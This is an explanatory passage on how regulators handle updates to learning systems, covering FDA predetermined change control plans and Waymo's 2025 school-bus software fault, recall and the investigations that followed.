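The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some updates authorised before making them. Under its guidance, finalised in December 2024, a predetermined change control plan should describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer needs no new marketing submission for updates that follow it. A plan can include updates that the device implements automatically, so the FDA leaves more room for learning in service than EASA does.

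A similar plan for the runway detector might allow retraining on new images from the same camera, with the same network design and ODD. It could require the retrained detector to pass a test on a sealed test set, limit how much worse it may become in any one condition, and state when the airline must return to the old version. The plan would not cover a new lens or a night-time ODD.

This would improve safety by shortening the delay between finding a fault and fixing it. But the regulator has to judge the tests before anyone knows what the update will break. For example, a plan for improving low-sun performance might not include a test for a fault that the retraining introduces.

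### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, traces this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and after the release the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus and should move.

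The school bus case shows why evidence from an old software version does not automatically apply to a new one. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but the fault appeared only with the August release. The case is an imperfect example of distribution shift, because the software changed, rather than the buses.

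Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. NHTSA learned from a media report of an incident that happened in Atlanta that same day, and opened an investigation on 17 October. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and installed it between 5 and 17 November. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last installation. At the rate NHTSA gives, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time.

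Some of the evidence came from outside the company. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district wanted the halt to last until Waymo could ensure its cars would obey the law. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix, and listed 12 related citations and no collisions.

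Violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There were no crash injuries, and investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. On this account, the car responded cautiously, and the error came from the remote assistant it used as a fallback. A software change that stops cars from moving out of a bus's way would not prevent such an error.

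On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix was therefore not enough, though this doesn't show that the rate of violations rose, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it and the report gives no mileage. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Citations count only the violations that someone recorded and pursued, so a random sample of the cars' encounters with school buses would be better evidence.
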